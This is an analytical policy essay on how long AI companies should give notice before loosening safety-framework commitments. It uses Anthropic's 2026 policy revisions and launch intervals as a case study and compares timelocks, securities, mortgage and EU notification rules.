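| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 42 | 60 |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 5 | 14 |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 2 | 14 |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 16 | 30 |

A 14-day notice would have been longer than six of the nine gaps, a 30-day notice longer than seven, and a 60-day notice longer than all nine. A 90-day notice would therefore do no better than a 60-day one on this measure.

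These counts overstate the effect of a notice rule, because companies facing one would have published earlier. Under a 30-day rule, Anthropic would have had to publish version 3.3 by 28 April for it to be in effect for Opus 4.8. Under a 90-day rule, it would have had to publish version 2.2 by 21 February 2025 for it to be in effect for Opus 4, more than a month before it actually published version 2.1.

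The old text would also not have blocked most of these launches. In version 2.0, for example, Anthropic extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late and argued that the shorter interval made teams rush. Keeping the three-month limit for another few weeks would have affected its testing schedule but probably not the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

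In the changelog for version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would no longer promise to define the tests for one safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under the old promise, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. It published that argument 52 days before Opus 4 launched, which gave readers more time to discuss it than a shorter notice period would have.

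Some rows depend on how one reads the revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced an ambiguous research threshold with the more demanding of its two readings, which loosens the policy only for someone who had assumed the less demanding one. OpenAI's version 2 stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability, but o3 might have passed the old persuasion test anyway. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision relaxed anything that applied to Gemini 2.0 Pro, so that row shows only how close together a revision and a launch can fall.

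How long the notice needs to run also depends on which launch it is meant to cover. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had, so the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 arguably mattered more for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic launched those two models on 9 June, 14 days after the revision. A 14-day notice from the revision would have ended on launch day, so the new threshold would still have applied to them.

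### How often Anthropic launches models

From late May to November 2026, Anthropic launched its main models at these intervals:

| Launch | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

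The last date comes from the system card, as Zinner reports it, and the launch may have been slightly later. The median interval is 39 days and the mean is 33. Both would be shorter if the table included smaller models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capability index, found a median of about seven weeks between releases at the top of that index.

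These intervals also help explain why a short gap between a revision and a launch doesn't prove motive. For a date picked at random between 28 May and 9 November, the next launch was about 20 days away on average, and no more than 14 days away about 41% of the time. When a company launches a model every five weeks or so, a revision made for any reason is likely to fall shortly before a launch.

Launches were rarer in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 came out 87 days apart, and a date picked at random from that interval would have had only about a 9% chance of falling within eight days of the Opus 4 launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came eight days before that launch, so its timing was probably no coincidence. The reason may have been innocent, since the company was about to apply the ASL-3 security standard for the first time and had reason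 to settle what the standard required. Critics suspected that it also wanted an easier standard, and we can't tell from the dates whether they were right.

At the 2026 pace of releases, a long notice period covers more than one launch. A 60-day notice for version 3.4 would have run until 6 September, so the old text would have applied to Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A 90-day notice would have run until 6 October and covered Opus 5.5 as well. Under the 90-day rule, a company that had not foreseen the need to loosen a commitment would have had to follow the old text for three launches in a row.

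Long notice periods would also overlap, because Anthropic has revised its policy about as often as it has launched models. The five versions it published from February to July 2026 came 37, 27, 27 and 43 days apart. With a 90-day notice, the loosenings in versions 3.3 and 3.4 would both have been pending from 8 July to 24 August, and readers would have had to track the text in force and two sets of future changes. A 60-day notice would still have left both pending for 17 days.

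Anthropic could avoid much of this by revising its safety framework less often. Its usage policy had gone more than a year without a change before the October revision, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The safety framework deals with less settled questions, and some of its 2026 revisions fixed faults that readers had found. But Anthropic could have published several of the smaller loosenings together without obvious harm.

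The pace of launches may soon change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Faster development makes short intervals between launches easier to sustain, though a company could instead take larger steps between models.

By December 2026, Anthropic's recent launch intervals were a poor guide to the next one, because it had slowed parts of its schedule. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first main stage of training for its next frontier model from November by at least six weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

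### How much time readers need

The interval between releases determines whether a notice lasts until the next launch, but not whether people have enough time to respond. They have to find the notice, compare the old and new texts, consult people who know the subject and publish any objections. The company then needs time to consider the objections before the change takes effect.

Judging changes to a safety policy takes longer than reading them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has 21 pages, and a careful reader with a marked copy could find every change in an afternoon. But a biologist may need to ask colleagues how scarce a certain skill is before saying whether Anthropic was right to base a weapons threshold on it.

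Anthropic gives external reviewers 30 days to review its Risk Reports, which is a larger job than reviewing a new version of a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 80 pages, and the reviewers must assess its evidence, its reasoning, and whether Anthropic was right to redact parts of it. If 30 days is enough for that, it should be enough for a new version of a threshold.

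In practice, reviews can take much longer. METR published its review on 5 November, 83 days after the Risk Report came out. That gap is an imperfect measure of review time, because METR was also preparing a broader assessment of Anthropic's research, for which it interviewed staff and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that this work had begun earlier in the year. Anthropic also redacted a lot of material, and agreeing on the redactions may have taken time.

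Thirty days is probably too short for checking confidential evidence behind a loosening. Such checks would require a notice period of three months or more. The company would do better to bring reviewers in while it drafts the change, so that they already know the evidence when the public notice begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, where he is chief executive, has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders whose access resembles that of employees. Such evaluators could review the evidence during drafting.

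New experiments would take even longer. Anthropic's own teams found three months too short for a thorough round of testing, and an outside group with less access could hardly do better. A notice period of one or two months lets people debate the existing evidence. They should also be able to ask for more, but they will seldom have time to produce it.

Anthropic corrected the ambiguous research threshold in version 3.0 after 37 days, which suggests how long the whole process takes. A 30-day notice would have ended a week before that correction. Anthropic might have worked faster with a deadline approaching, but the people involved had no reason to delay.

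Anthropic's deadlines for customers, such as the 35 days for its usage policy, are also about a month. The company announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* on 30 October 2026 that it would remove a faster mode of Opus 4.8 on 30 November, which gave developers 31 days to switch to another model. Customers use that time to adapt, so it is only a rough guide to how long critics need.

A reasonable minimum notice period is about 45 days. That allows a week for people to learn of the notice, 30 days to examine the change and comment, and a week or so for the company to decide whether to go ahead. The two one-week estimates are guesses. The 30 days come from Anthropic's practice with reviewers, and experience with version 3.0 suggests the total is about right.

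The estimate assumes that a company publishes its reasons for the change along with the text. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section on the changes in versions 3.3 and 3.4, but the company published it 80 days after version 3.3 and 37 days after version 3.4. If readers have to wait for explanations like these, they can spend most of a 45-day notice period guessing why the company made the change.

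Small changes need less time than this, and comprehensive rewrites may need more. But if a company set different periods for each, it would have a reason to split a rewrite into small changes, or to describe a major change as a small one. A single period for all loosenings is simpler and harder to game.

### Timelocks on blockchain software

Some blockchain developers already use software to enforce a waiting period before an upgrade takes effect. Their programs hold other people's money, and a careless or dishonest upgrade could lose or steal all of it. Many projects therefore use a timelock, a program that stores an approved upgrade and prevents anyone from activating it until a fixed time has passed. Users can read the new code during the wait and withdraw their money if they don't like it.

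L2BEAT, a website that tracks networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, rates their maturity partly by how long users have to leave before an upgrade they do not want. The middle stage generally requires at least seven days, and the highest requires 30. A designated security council can act faster in some circumstances, such as to repair a dangerous bug.

L2BEAT measures the time users actually have to leave, which it calls the exit window. This can be shorter than the timelock. If an upgrade must wait ten days but the network's operator can ignore a withdrawal request for three of them, a user who acts at once has an exit window of seven days.

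The same subtraction applies to a notice about a safety framework. If a company publishes a 30-day notice on an obscure page and readers discover it on day ten, they have 20 days to respond. Good publicity therefore helps readers as much as a longer period would, without delaying the company.

L2BEAT's minimum notice is seven or 30 days, depending on what users must do, even if a network's developers release upgrades every week. This supports basing the minimum for AI frameworks on reading time, since people don't read faster when models launch more often.

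The numbers carry over less well. A blockchain user who dislikes an upgrade can withdraw their money within days without convincing anyone else, but someone who objects to a looser safety threshold has to persuade the company, which takes arguments, allies and time. The software also enforces the timelock, whereas an AI company could break its own notice rule and face only the consequences that its staff, customers or the law imposed.

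Timelocks also suggest a way to deal with companies that publish loosenings just in case. In the timelock used by Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, an approved change expires if nobody activates it within 14 days of the end of the wait. An AI company could similarly commit to giving notice again if it hasn't adopted a published loosening within, say, 30 days of the end of the notice period. It then couldn't keep approved loosenings ready for whenever a model release required one.

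### Fixed periods and periods tied to releases

The simplest rule sets a fixed number of days. Alternatively, the notice period could match the company's own release interval, so that a loosening takes effect only after one full interval. If a company launches a model every R days, the next launch is never more than R days away. A notice of R days will therefore still be running at the next launch, unless the company publishes it on a launch day, in which case it ends just as the next model comes out. Any shorter notice would end before the next launch if the company published it early enough in the interval.

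A third option is to require a fixed period or one release interval, whichever is longer. The table shows the results for different launch rates, using 45 days as the fixed period.

| Pattern of launches | Fixed 45 days | One release interval | Longer of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 14 days | 45 days, covering about three launches | 14 days, too short for review | 45 days |
| Every 39 days | 45 days, covering at least one launch | 39 days | 45 days |
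| Every 90 days | 45 days, missing the next launch about half the time | 90 days | 90 days |
| Paused indefinitely | 45 days | No end date if the rule waits for the next launch | No end date unless the rule sets a maximum |

A notice period tied to releases gets shorter as launches speed up, which is when people outside the company most need time to catch up. With a launch every 14 days, readers would have two weeks to examine a change that may deserve six. A fixed period avoids this, but it covers more launches as the pace increases, so it becomes more demanding for a company that discovers late that it needs to loosen a commitment.

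The company also controls when it launches models. If a loosening takes effect after the next launch, the company can end the wait by releasing a minor update the day after giving notice. To prevent this, the rule would have to define which launches count, and people would argue about the definition whenever it mattered.

Basing the notice period on an average of past release intervals makes it harder to shorten the period with minor updates, but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic's five most recent intervals have a median of 39 days. Suppose it had released one minor update in the middle of the 45-day interval and another in the middle of the 48-day one. If both counted as launches, the median would have fallen to 23 days. The company would have had good commercial reasons for each update, and nobody could have shown that it was trying to shorten the notice period.

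A pause creates the opposite problem. If Anthropic had to wait for its next frontier launch before a loosening could take effect, its current pause on general releases would postpone the loosening indefinitely. The company could end the wait only by launching a model, and a safety rule should not give a cautious company a reason to launch. Basing the notice period on the average interval between past launches would avoid this, as would capping it at, for example, 90 days.

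Anthropic is trying out a different waiting period, a mild version of the legal "speed limits" on using AI to improve AI that Amodei proposes in his November essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest, six more generations of Claude might bring them to a far more dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that process. His complaint makes sense for a wait meant to slow development, because the value of such a wait lies in the total delay. A notice period for loosening commitments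 has a different purpose, and 14 days may be enough for part of it. A 14-day notice period would have kept the old text in force at six of the nine launches in the table of revisions.

Fourteen days would still be too short for the full process of reading, objecting and deciding. The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends also points to a problem with voluntary rules, because a company that binds only itself has a commercial reason to choose a shorter wait than it thinks everyone should observe. If AI developers adopt notice periods one at a time, the first ones may well be too short.

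A fixed period of 60 days seems the best choice under the conditions of 2026. It is longer than the 45 days readers need, the longest recent interval between Anthropic's launches (48 days) and the longest gap in the table of revisions (52 days). At the current pace, it therefore does what the longer-of-two rule would do, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a launch. A 90-day period would probably give readers more time than they need for most changes. It would also be more likely to delay a launch, and Mathur reports that Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

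The case for 60 days would weaken if launches became much rarer. With a launch every 90 days, a 60-day notice would end before the next launch about a third of the time if the company published at random, and every time if the company planned for it. The longer-of-two rule with a 90-day maximum would then be better at stopping last-minute changes. But a company that plans its loosenings can avoid delay under either rule. The notice then benefits the public only by giving people time to read and respond, so reading time is the firmer basis for a minimum.

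Cutting a notice period from 60 days to 30 lets a company loosen its safety commitments sooner, so the cut is itself a loosening and should take effect only after the full 60 days. Otherwise, a company with an urgent launch could shorten the notice period and loosen a safety threshold on the same day.

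## Whether a revised proposal restarts the clock

A company that has published a proposal to loosen a safety commitment may want to revise the proposal before the notice period ends, perhaps because a reader has found a fault in it. A notice rule must specify whether this triggers a restart, meaning a new notice period that begins on the day of the revision.

Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises beginners' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points. On 1 March the company proposes to raise that threshold to 20 points. With 60 days' notice, the change would take effect on 30 April. On 20 April a biologist persuades the company that 20 is too high, and it lowers the proposed figure to 15. If every edit restarts the clock, the 15-point threshold can't take effect until 19 June, which is 50 days later than the company could have raised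 the threshold if it had ignored her.

If no edit restarts the clock, the company can propose a threshold of 11 points on 1 March, which few people will bother to oppose, and raise it to 40 on 29 April. The 40-point threshold then takes effect the next day.

### Full restart or none

A full restart is the easiest rule to apply because nobody has to judge whether an edit matters. It also ensures that the exact text that takes effect has been public for 60 days.

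If each revision restarts the clock, it delays the company by as many days as have already run. Accepting an objection on day 5 adds five days, while accepting one on day 55 adds 55. The reviewers who take longest to check the evidence therefore have the least chance of changing the company's mind.

The company can also easily avoid a full restart. Tightening requires no waiting period, so it could let the 20-point threshold take effect on 30 April and lower it to 15 on 1 May. It would face a new notice period only if it made the same correction before the deadline, so a company that understands the rule will adopt a text it knows to be faulty and correct it afterwards.

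If revisions don't restart the clock, a company can accept good corrections until the last day, but readers can't be sure the text they are studying is the one that will take effect. A promise to make only changes that respond to comments wouldn't help much, because in any large debate somebody will have asked for a looser rule.

### Graded extensions in tender offers

American securities law uses a compromise for tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders by a deadline. Bidders often change the price partway through, and shareholders who had already decided then have to reconsider.

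Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 14e-1 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a bidder to keep its offer open for at least 20 business days. If the bidder changes the price, the percentage of shares it wants or the fee it pays dealers, it must keep the offer open for at least ten business days after giving notice of the change. The SEC (1986) applied this ten-day minimum to increases as well as decreases.

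The ten days can overlap with the original 20. If the change comes on business day *t*, the offer can close on the later of day 20 and day *t* + 10. A new price on day 8 therefore doesn't delay the close, but one on day 20 delays it by ten days.

Other material changes generally call for five business days, though less may be enough if shareholders still have time to consider the change, according to the SEC staff's answers in *Tender Offer Rules and Schedules* (2026). The staff also treat some changes as material even when the price stays the same. A bidder that launches an offer without enough money and later secures a loan must tell shareholders, and must extend the offer if it tells them too close to the deadline. A bidder that already had a committed lender, and had warned that it might use other funds, can switch to those funds without making a material change.

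A further waiting period applies to some offers in which the bidder pays with its own securities. The end of the relevant rule, included in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dissemination of certain tender offers by the use of stockholder lists* (2014), requires 20 business days if the first prospectus was materially deficient. The bidder has to start again because that prospectus did not give shareholders the information they needed.

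*SEC Allows Shortened Tender Offer Periods* (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 order that cut the minimum offer period to 10 business days for certain all-cash offers. Bidders using it must announce a new price by the fifth business day before the close, and other material changes by the second business day before. The wait after a price change is therefore still half the minimum offer period. The order excludes hostile bids, and if a rival bidder appears, the offer must stay open for at least 20 business days.

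With similar proportions, a 60-day notice rule would give readers 30 days after a revision that loosens the framework further and 15 days after any other substantive change. Accepting the biologist's correction of 20 April would delay the effective date by five days, to 5 May. The switch to 40 points on 29 April would move it to 29 May.

Thirty days is still too short for the 40-point threshold, since readers would have had 60 if the company had proposed it at the start. A company could exploit the shorter period by always keeping a mild proposal pending and swapping in whatever it needed later, which would halve the real notice period. Shareholders can manage with a shorter second period because they have already studied the bidder and a new price is a single number, but a much higher threshold may raise questions that nobody had reason to ask about the first proposal.

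Short extensions suit changes that do not loosen the proposal better. For example, a company might replace the evidence behind the proposal, or discover that it would benefit a pending model the company had not listed. The wording of the proposed rule would not change, but some readers would judge it differently, and a 15-day extension would give them time to respond.

The 60-day clock should pause while a company has taken down its marked copy or has not published its list of affected models. Similarly, under Rule 14e-1, the required periods stop running while a bidder has failed to file its offer documents electronically.

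### Restarting when a revision goes further than the notice

American mortgage rules specify in advance which changes restart a waiting period. A lender must give the borrower a Closing Disclosure, which sets out the final terms, at least three business days before the loan closes. Under 12 CFR 1026.19(f)(2), the borrower gets a new three-day wait if the disclosed annual percentage rate (the loan's yearly cost, including certain fees) becomes inaccurate, if the lender changes the type of loan (for example, from a fixed rate to an adjustable one), or if the lender adds a penalty for early repayment. The lender must also correct other errors, but those corrections don't require a new wait.

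Small errors in a mortgage's annual percentage rate don't restart the waiting period. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *TILA-RESPA Integrated Disclosure FAQs*, the rate is accurate if it falls within a legal tolerance. One tolerance covers a rate that is wrong because the lender overstated the finance charge, so a borrower whose loan turns out cheaper than disclosed may not have to wait again.

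A list of triggers lets everyone know in advance which changes will restart the clock. For an AI framework, it could include raising a threshold, dropping a safeguard and narrowing the set of models that a duty covers. But mortgages are standard products, while nobody could have listed in advance all the ways Anthropic's policy has changed. A list from 2025 would probably have missed the "coverage date" that let Anthropic leave a new model out of its August Risk Report.

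The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) describes the changes that restart the clock more broadly. It requires member states to notify the European Commission of draft technical regulations, such as product standards, and normally to wait three months before adopting them. The wait gives the Commission and other countries time to object to barriers to trade. According to the wording reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, a country must notify a draft again if it makes changes "significantly altering its scope", shortens the planned timetable, adds requirements or makes them more restrictive. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* confirms that the second notification brings a new standstill period.

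The directive protects traders from restrictions, so a country must restart the clock when it makes its draft stricter. A notice rule for AI frameworks would restart it when a company made its proposal looser. The directive also restarts the clock when a country shortens its timetable, and that trigger would work unchanged for AI frameworks. If a company gives 120 days' notice of a change and later brings the date forward to day 60, people who planned their review around the longer period lose half their time.

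A revised proposal should be compared with the published notice. It needs a new notice period if it would allow something that neither the rule in force nor the first proposal allowed. By this test, the change from 20 points to 15 does not restart the clock, because every model exempt from the stronger safeguards at 15 would also have been exempt at 20. The clock does restart when 11 points becomes 40, because a model that adds 30 points would have needed the safeguards under both the rule in force and the first proposal.

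American courts apply a looser test when a federal agency adopts a rule that differs from the one it proposed. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that interested people should have anticipated that the agency might make the change. Otherwise, the agency must give notice and take comments again. The test lets agencies revise a proposal in response to comments, since an agency that could never change its proposal would have little reason to ask for them.

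The Supreme Court allowed a large change between a proposed rule and the final one in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). The Department of Labor had proposed that home-care companions employed by some outside companies should keep minimum-wage and overtime protection, but its final rule exempted them. The Court held that readers could have foreseen this, because an agency that proposes something may decide against it.

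A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005). The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed to write into its rules that air-pollution permits must include adequate monitoring, even if that meant adding to existing requirements. But its final rule took the reverse position, that permitting authorities could not add such monitoring on that basis. The court called this a "surprise switcheroo" and struck the rule down.

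In both cases an agency proposed more protection and ended up with less, though lawyers can find differences between them. A company and its critics would have similar trouble predicting how the test applied to a safety framework, with no judge to settle it. The test also favours vague first notices. If a company announces that it is reconsidering how it measures biological risk, a reader can anticipate almost any new threshold. Comparing the two texts is a narrower test, and it gives the company a reason to be specific in its first notice.

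### Separate clocks for separate clauses

If revising one clause restarts the notice period for the whole package, the company has a reason not to fix faults in that clause. Giving each clause its own notice period avoids this. Suppose a company proposes changes to ten clauses on 1 March, with 60 days' notice, and revises one of the changes on 20 April. The other nine can still take effect on 30 April.

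But clauses depend on each other, so revising a definition postpones every clause that uses it. A framework with three or four effective dates may also be hard to follow, so the company would have to publish a single copy of the text in force on each date.

An even more precise clock counts days separately for each permission. If the old rule forbids an action, the company may take it only after the pending text has allowed it for 60 days in a row. Suppose the company proposes on 1 March to drop the stronger safeguards for models that add up to 20 points, then raises the limit to 25 on 20 April. From 30 April, it may release a model that adds 18 points without those safeguards, because both limits allow it. A model that adds 22 points has to wait until 19 June, 60 days after the company first published a text that would exempt it.

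This lets the company keep the days it has served on the parts of the proposal it leaves unchanged, so a revision doesn't have to restart either the whole clock or none of it. It also stops the company from benefiting by giving way to critics and then reversing itself. If the company cuts the figure from 20 to 15 on 20 March and restores it to 20 on 20 April, the model that adds 18 points has to wait until 19 June, because the pending text did not allow it between those dates.

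Counting permissions is harder when the clauses have no numbers in them. The outside reviewer who classifies changes can then ask whether the first text clearly allowed the action. If it didn't, the action needs a new 60-day notice period. Ambiguity therefore counts against the company, which seems fair because the company wrote the text.

Readers should also have a minimum time to review the final wording, even if every revision makes the proposal milder. Fifteen days, a quarter of the full period, would match the SEC's ratio of five days to 20. A revision before day 46 that loosened nothing further would then cause no delay.

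People also have to learn about the revision. A neighbouring paragraph of the mortgage regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), requires corrected disclosures to include all the changed terms. If the lender mails them, the borrower is treated as having received them three business days after mailing. A company should announce a revision as widely as the first notice. It should also mark the changes against both the first proposal and the current rule, so that people who read the first proposal can see at once what is different.

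### Anthropic's 2026 revisions under a 60-day notice

Suppose that a 60-day rule had applied in 2026 and that Anthropic had published versions 3.0 to 3.4 on their actual dates, but as revisions of one pending proposal.

| Version | Published | Main changes | Full restart moves everything to | Separate clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the general promise to pause; adds Risk Reports | 25 April | New duties at once; loosenings on 25 April |
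| 3.1 | 2 April | Rewords the research threshold | 1 June | Threshold on 1 June |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust more powers | 28 June | At once |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewords the weapons threshold; narrows the trigger for extra risk analyses | 25 July | Tightening at once; loosenings on 25 July |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Raises the research threshold; changes who sees Risk Reports and what they cover | 6 September | Tightening at once; loosenings on 6 September |

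Each revision arrives before the previous deadline, so full restarts keep pushing the deadline back, and nothing takes effect until 6 September, 194 days after the first proposal. Version 3.2 alone adds 27 days, although it only strengthened oversight by the Trust.

Version 3.1 shows the harm more clearly. Under full restart, correcting the ambiguous research threshold on day 37 would have delayed the whole rewrite from 25 April to 1 June. The same version also clarified that Anthropic may pause development when the policy doesn't require it to. That clarification removed nothing from the policy, but it alone would have restarted the clock.

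If no revision restarted the clock, versions 3.0 and 3.1 would both have taken effect on 25 April, and readers would have had 23 days to review the corrected threshold. The other three versions came after that date, so Anthropic would have had to propose them separately. If one of the loosenings in those versions had been ready by 24 April, Anthropic could have added it to the package with one day's notice.

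Graded extensions would produce a date in between. If the new wording of the research threshold counted as a further loosening, a 30-day extension from 2 April would move the package to 2 May. Version 3.2 appeared on 29 April, and unless the rule exempted tightenings, a 15-day extension from that date would move the package again, to 14 May.

If revisions are compared with the notice, the date the February package takes effect depends on how one reads February's ambiguous threshold. If the threshold already required the rate of AI progress to double, version 3.1 loosened nothing further, and the package takes effect on 25 April. If doubling researchers' productivity was enough, version 3.1 raised the threshold beyond what the notice had covered, which restarts the clock for the whole package and moves the date to 1 June. Version 3.3 then arrives before 1 June and loosens more, and version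 3.4 arrives before the next deadline, so the date slips to 6 September, 134 days later than under the first reading.

With separate clocks, the same ambiguity delays only one threshold, by 37 days. The February clauses that Anthropic did not revise take effect on 25 April.

The narrower commitments that replaced the promise to pause rely on the research threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If each clause had its own date, the old promise would end on 25 April, while the threshold its replacement relies on would still be pending until 1 June.

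Counting the notice days separately for each permission solves this. From 25 April to 1 June, Anthropic would have to treat a model as highly capable if it crossed the threshold under either the February or the April wording. From 1 June, only the April wording would apply. The July wording, which makes the threshold harder to cross, would apply from 6 September.

In practice these dates would have been different, because a company adapts its revisions to the rule it faces. Under full restart, Anthropic would probably have left the February package unchanged and published later changes as separate proposals. It might also have waited until the package took effect to correct the ambiguous threshold. Under separate clocks, it would not have had that reason to wait.

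### First notices that ask for too much

If revisions that make a proposal milder don't restart the clock, a company can gain by asking for more than it wants. Suppose it wants a threshold of 25 points, proposes 60 on 1 March and cuts the figure to 25 on 29 April. By then critics have spent two months arguing against 60, and the cut looks like a concession.

Requiring at least 15 days' notice of the final wording gives critics until 14 May to respond to it. The company could avoid that wait by letting the 60-point threshold take effect on 30 April and tightening it the next day. But few boards would want to defend that threshold as the company's actual policy, even for a day.

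A company should also have to intend to adopt what it publishes. SEC staff remind bidders that once they have filed an offer document, they must genuinely intend to go ahead. A notice rule could require the board to confirm that it intends to adopt the text as published, subject to comments. Such a statement is easy to make and hard to disprove, but requiring it would still make the tactic riskier, since employees might know what figure the company really wanted.

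Notices that give a range or a list of options create a similar problem. If a company proposes a threshold "between 15 and 60 points", readers can't tell which threshold they would be opposing. The notice should count only for the mildest option. The company could then adopt 15 points after 60 days, but would need a new notice for anything higher.

### Notices held in reserve

A company could also publish loosenings just in case, so that the 60 days pass long before anyone knows which model would benefit. An expiry date like the one in Compound's timelock limits this. With a 30-day limit, a loosening proposed on 1 March becomes available on 30 April and lapses on 30 May.

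A company could avoid the expiry date by publishing the same notice again every 30 days. It would always have three notices open, and could act on the next as soon as one lapsed. The rule could therefore make the company wait 60 days after a notice lapses before proposing the same change again. Each cycle would then last 150 days, and the company could adopt the loosening on only 30 of those days.

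A company can get around the expiry date by adopting the change straight away and using it later. Outsiders are still better off, because a looser rule in force has to appear in the company's published policy, where customers and employees are more likely to notice it than in a forgotten notice on a website.

A notice procedure also needs a recorded outcome. According to the European Commission, member states must end the EU procedure by sending in the final text or reporting that they have abandoned the draft. This lets other countries check whether the government took their reactions into account. On the day a notice lapses, an AI company could likewise publish the final text or report that it has abandoned the proposal, with a short account of the objections it received.

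Some loosenings depend on events outside the company, as in OpenAI's clause about competitors that release high-risk systems. A company might reasonably want to give notice of such a change in advance and keep the notice open for longer than 30 days.

Tender-offer law has a useful test for when a notice could be conditional. A bidder may attach conditions to its offer, but the SEC staff say that the conditions must rest on objective criteria and be outside the bidder's control. If the bidder could decide at its "sole" discretion whether a condition had been met, the offer would be illusory. By that standard, a company could keep a notice open for an event that others can verify, such as a named competitor releasing a model that scores above a stated level on a public test, but not until the company itself judges that "the competitive situation has changed".

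### Many small steps

Suppose a company wants to raise its threshold from 10 points to 20 without attracting much opposition. It could publish five notices 60 days apart, each raising the threshold by 2 points. The threshold would then reach 20 on day 300, instead of day 60 with a single notice. Waiting an extra 240 days to make the change less conspicuous is not worthwhile if the company has a launch coming. It could avoid most of that delay by publishing all five notices in the same week, but then readers would see what it was doing.

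A rule that treats minor revisions leniently is easier to get around in small steps. If revisions of up to 2 points caused only a short extension, a company could make several in a row while its proposal was pending, and together they could amount to a large change. The mortgage rules avoid this by comparing the actual percentage rate with the disclosed one, so a series of small errors counts as one large error. A notice rule should likewise compare every revision with the first notice, not the latest draft.

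The same idea works across separate notices. Each notice could include the affected clause as it stood 12 months earlier and describe the total change since then. In the example, the fifth notice would show that the threshold had moved from 10 points to 20, and the company would have to justify the doubling. In its July 2026 changelog, Anthropic explained the latest edit to its research threshold in detail but did not say how far the threshold had moved since February.

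The changes taken together should affect what the company has to explain, and perhaps how closely the outside reviewer looks, but they should not lengthen the notice period. Some clauses change often because the first version was poor, and a longer wait for each correction would give the company a reason to leave bad drafting in place.

### Withdrawing a proposal and filing it again

A company that meets strong opposition can withdraw its proposal and publish the same text a few months later, when critics are busy with something else. The rule should require a full new notice period, because critics reasonably stop preparing objections once a company says it has dropped a change.

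The company should have to give its reasons both when it withdraws a proposed loosening and when it files it again. In the SEC staff's view, a bidder that ends its offer "pursuant to the offer conditions" without saying which condition applied may have left out a material fact. A company that withdraws a loosening could say whether it had changed its mind, lacked evidence or no longer needed the change. If it later files the text again, it should link the new notice to the old one and answer the objections people raised the first time. Critics could then resubmit their earlier work instead of starting over.

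Withdrawal is more complicated if the company has already adopted the stricter half of a package. In the worked example, Anthropic's duty to publish Risk Reports applies from 24 February, while the promise to pause stays in force until 25 April. If Anthropic had withdrawn the package in March, it could not have dropped the Risk Reports on the same day, because removing a duty that is in force is a loosening. It would have been bound by both the reporting duty and the old promise for at least another 60 days. A company that wants to avoid this can state in its first notice that the new duties begin only when the loosenings do.

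## Which models the old rule still binds: training runs, internal use and pending launches

The old commitment binds every model until the notice period ends. When the loosened one takes effect, a developer will usually have one model in training, another under evaluation and perhaps a third that only its staff can use. A notice rule has to specify whether the old commitment still binds any of them.

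### From training to launch

A new model goes through roughly five steps. The company trains it, tests its capabilities, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, lets staff use it and releases it to the public. The order varies, because staff may start using a model before the company has finished testing it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2025, applied rules at several of these steps. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, Anthropic compared the new model with any existing model that needed ASL-3 security. It promised to pause training if the new model was at least as capable and the security was not ready. It also promised a full round of tests once a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) of the last model it had fully tested. Ideally, the tests and the decision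 would take about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold, and they had to tell the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying it.

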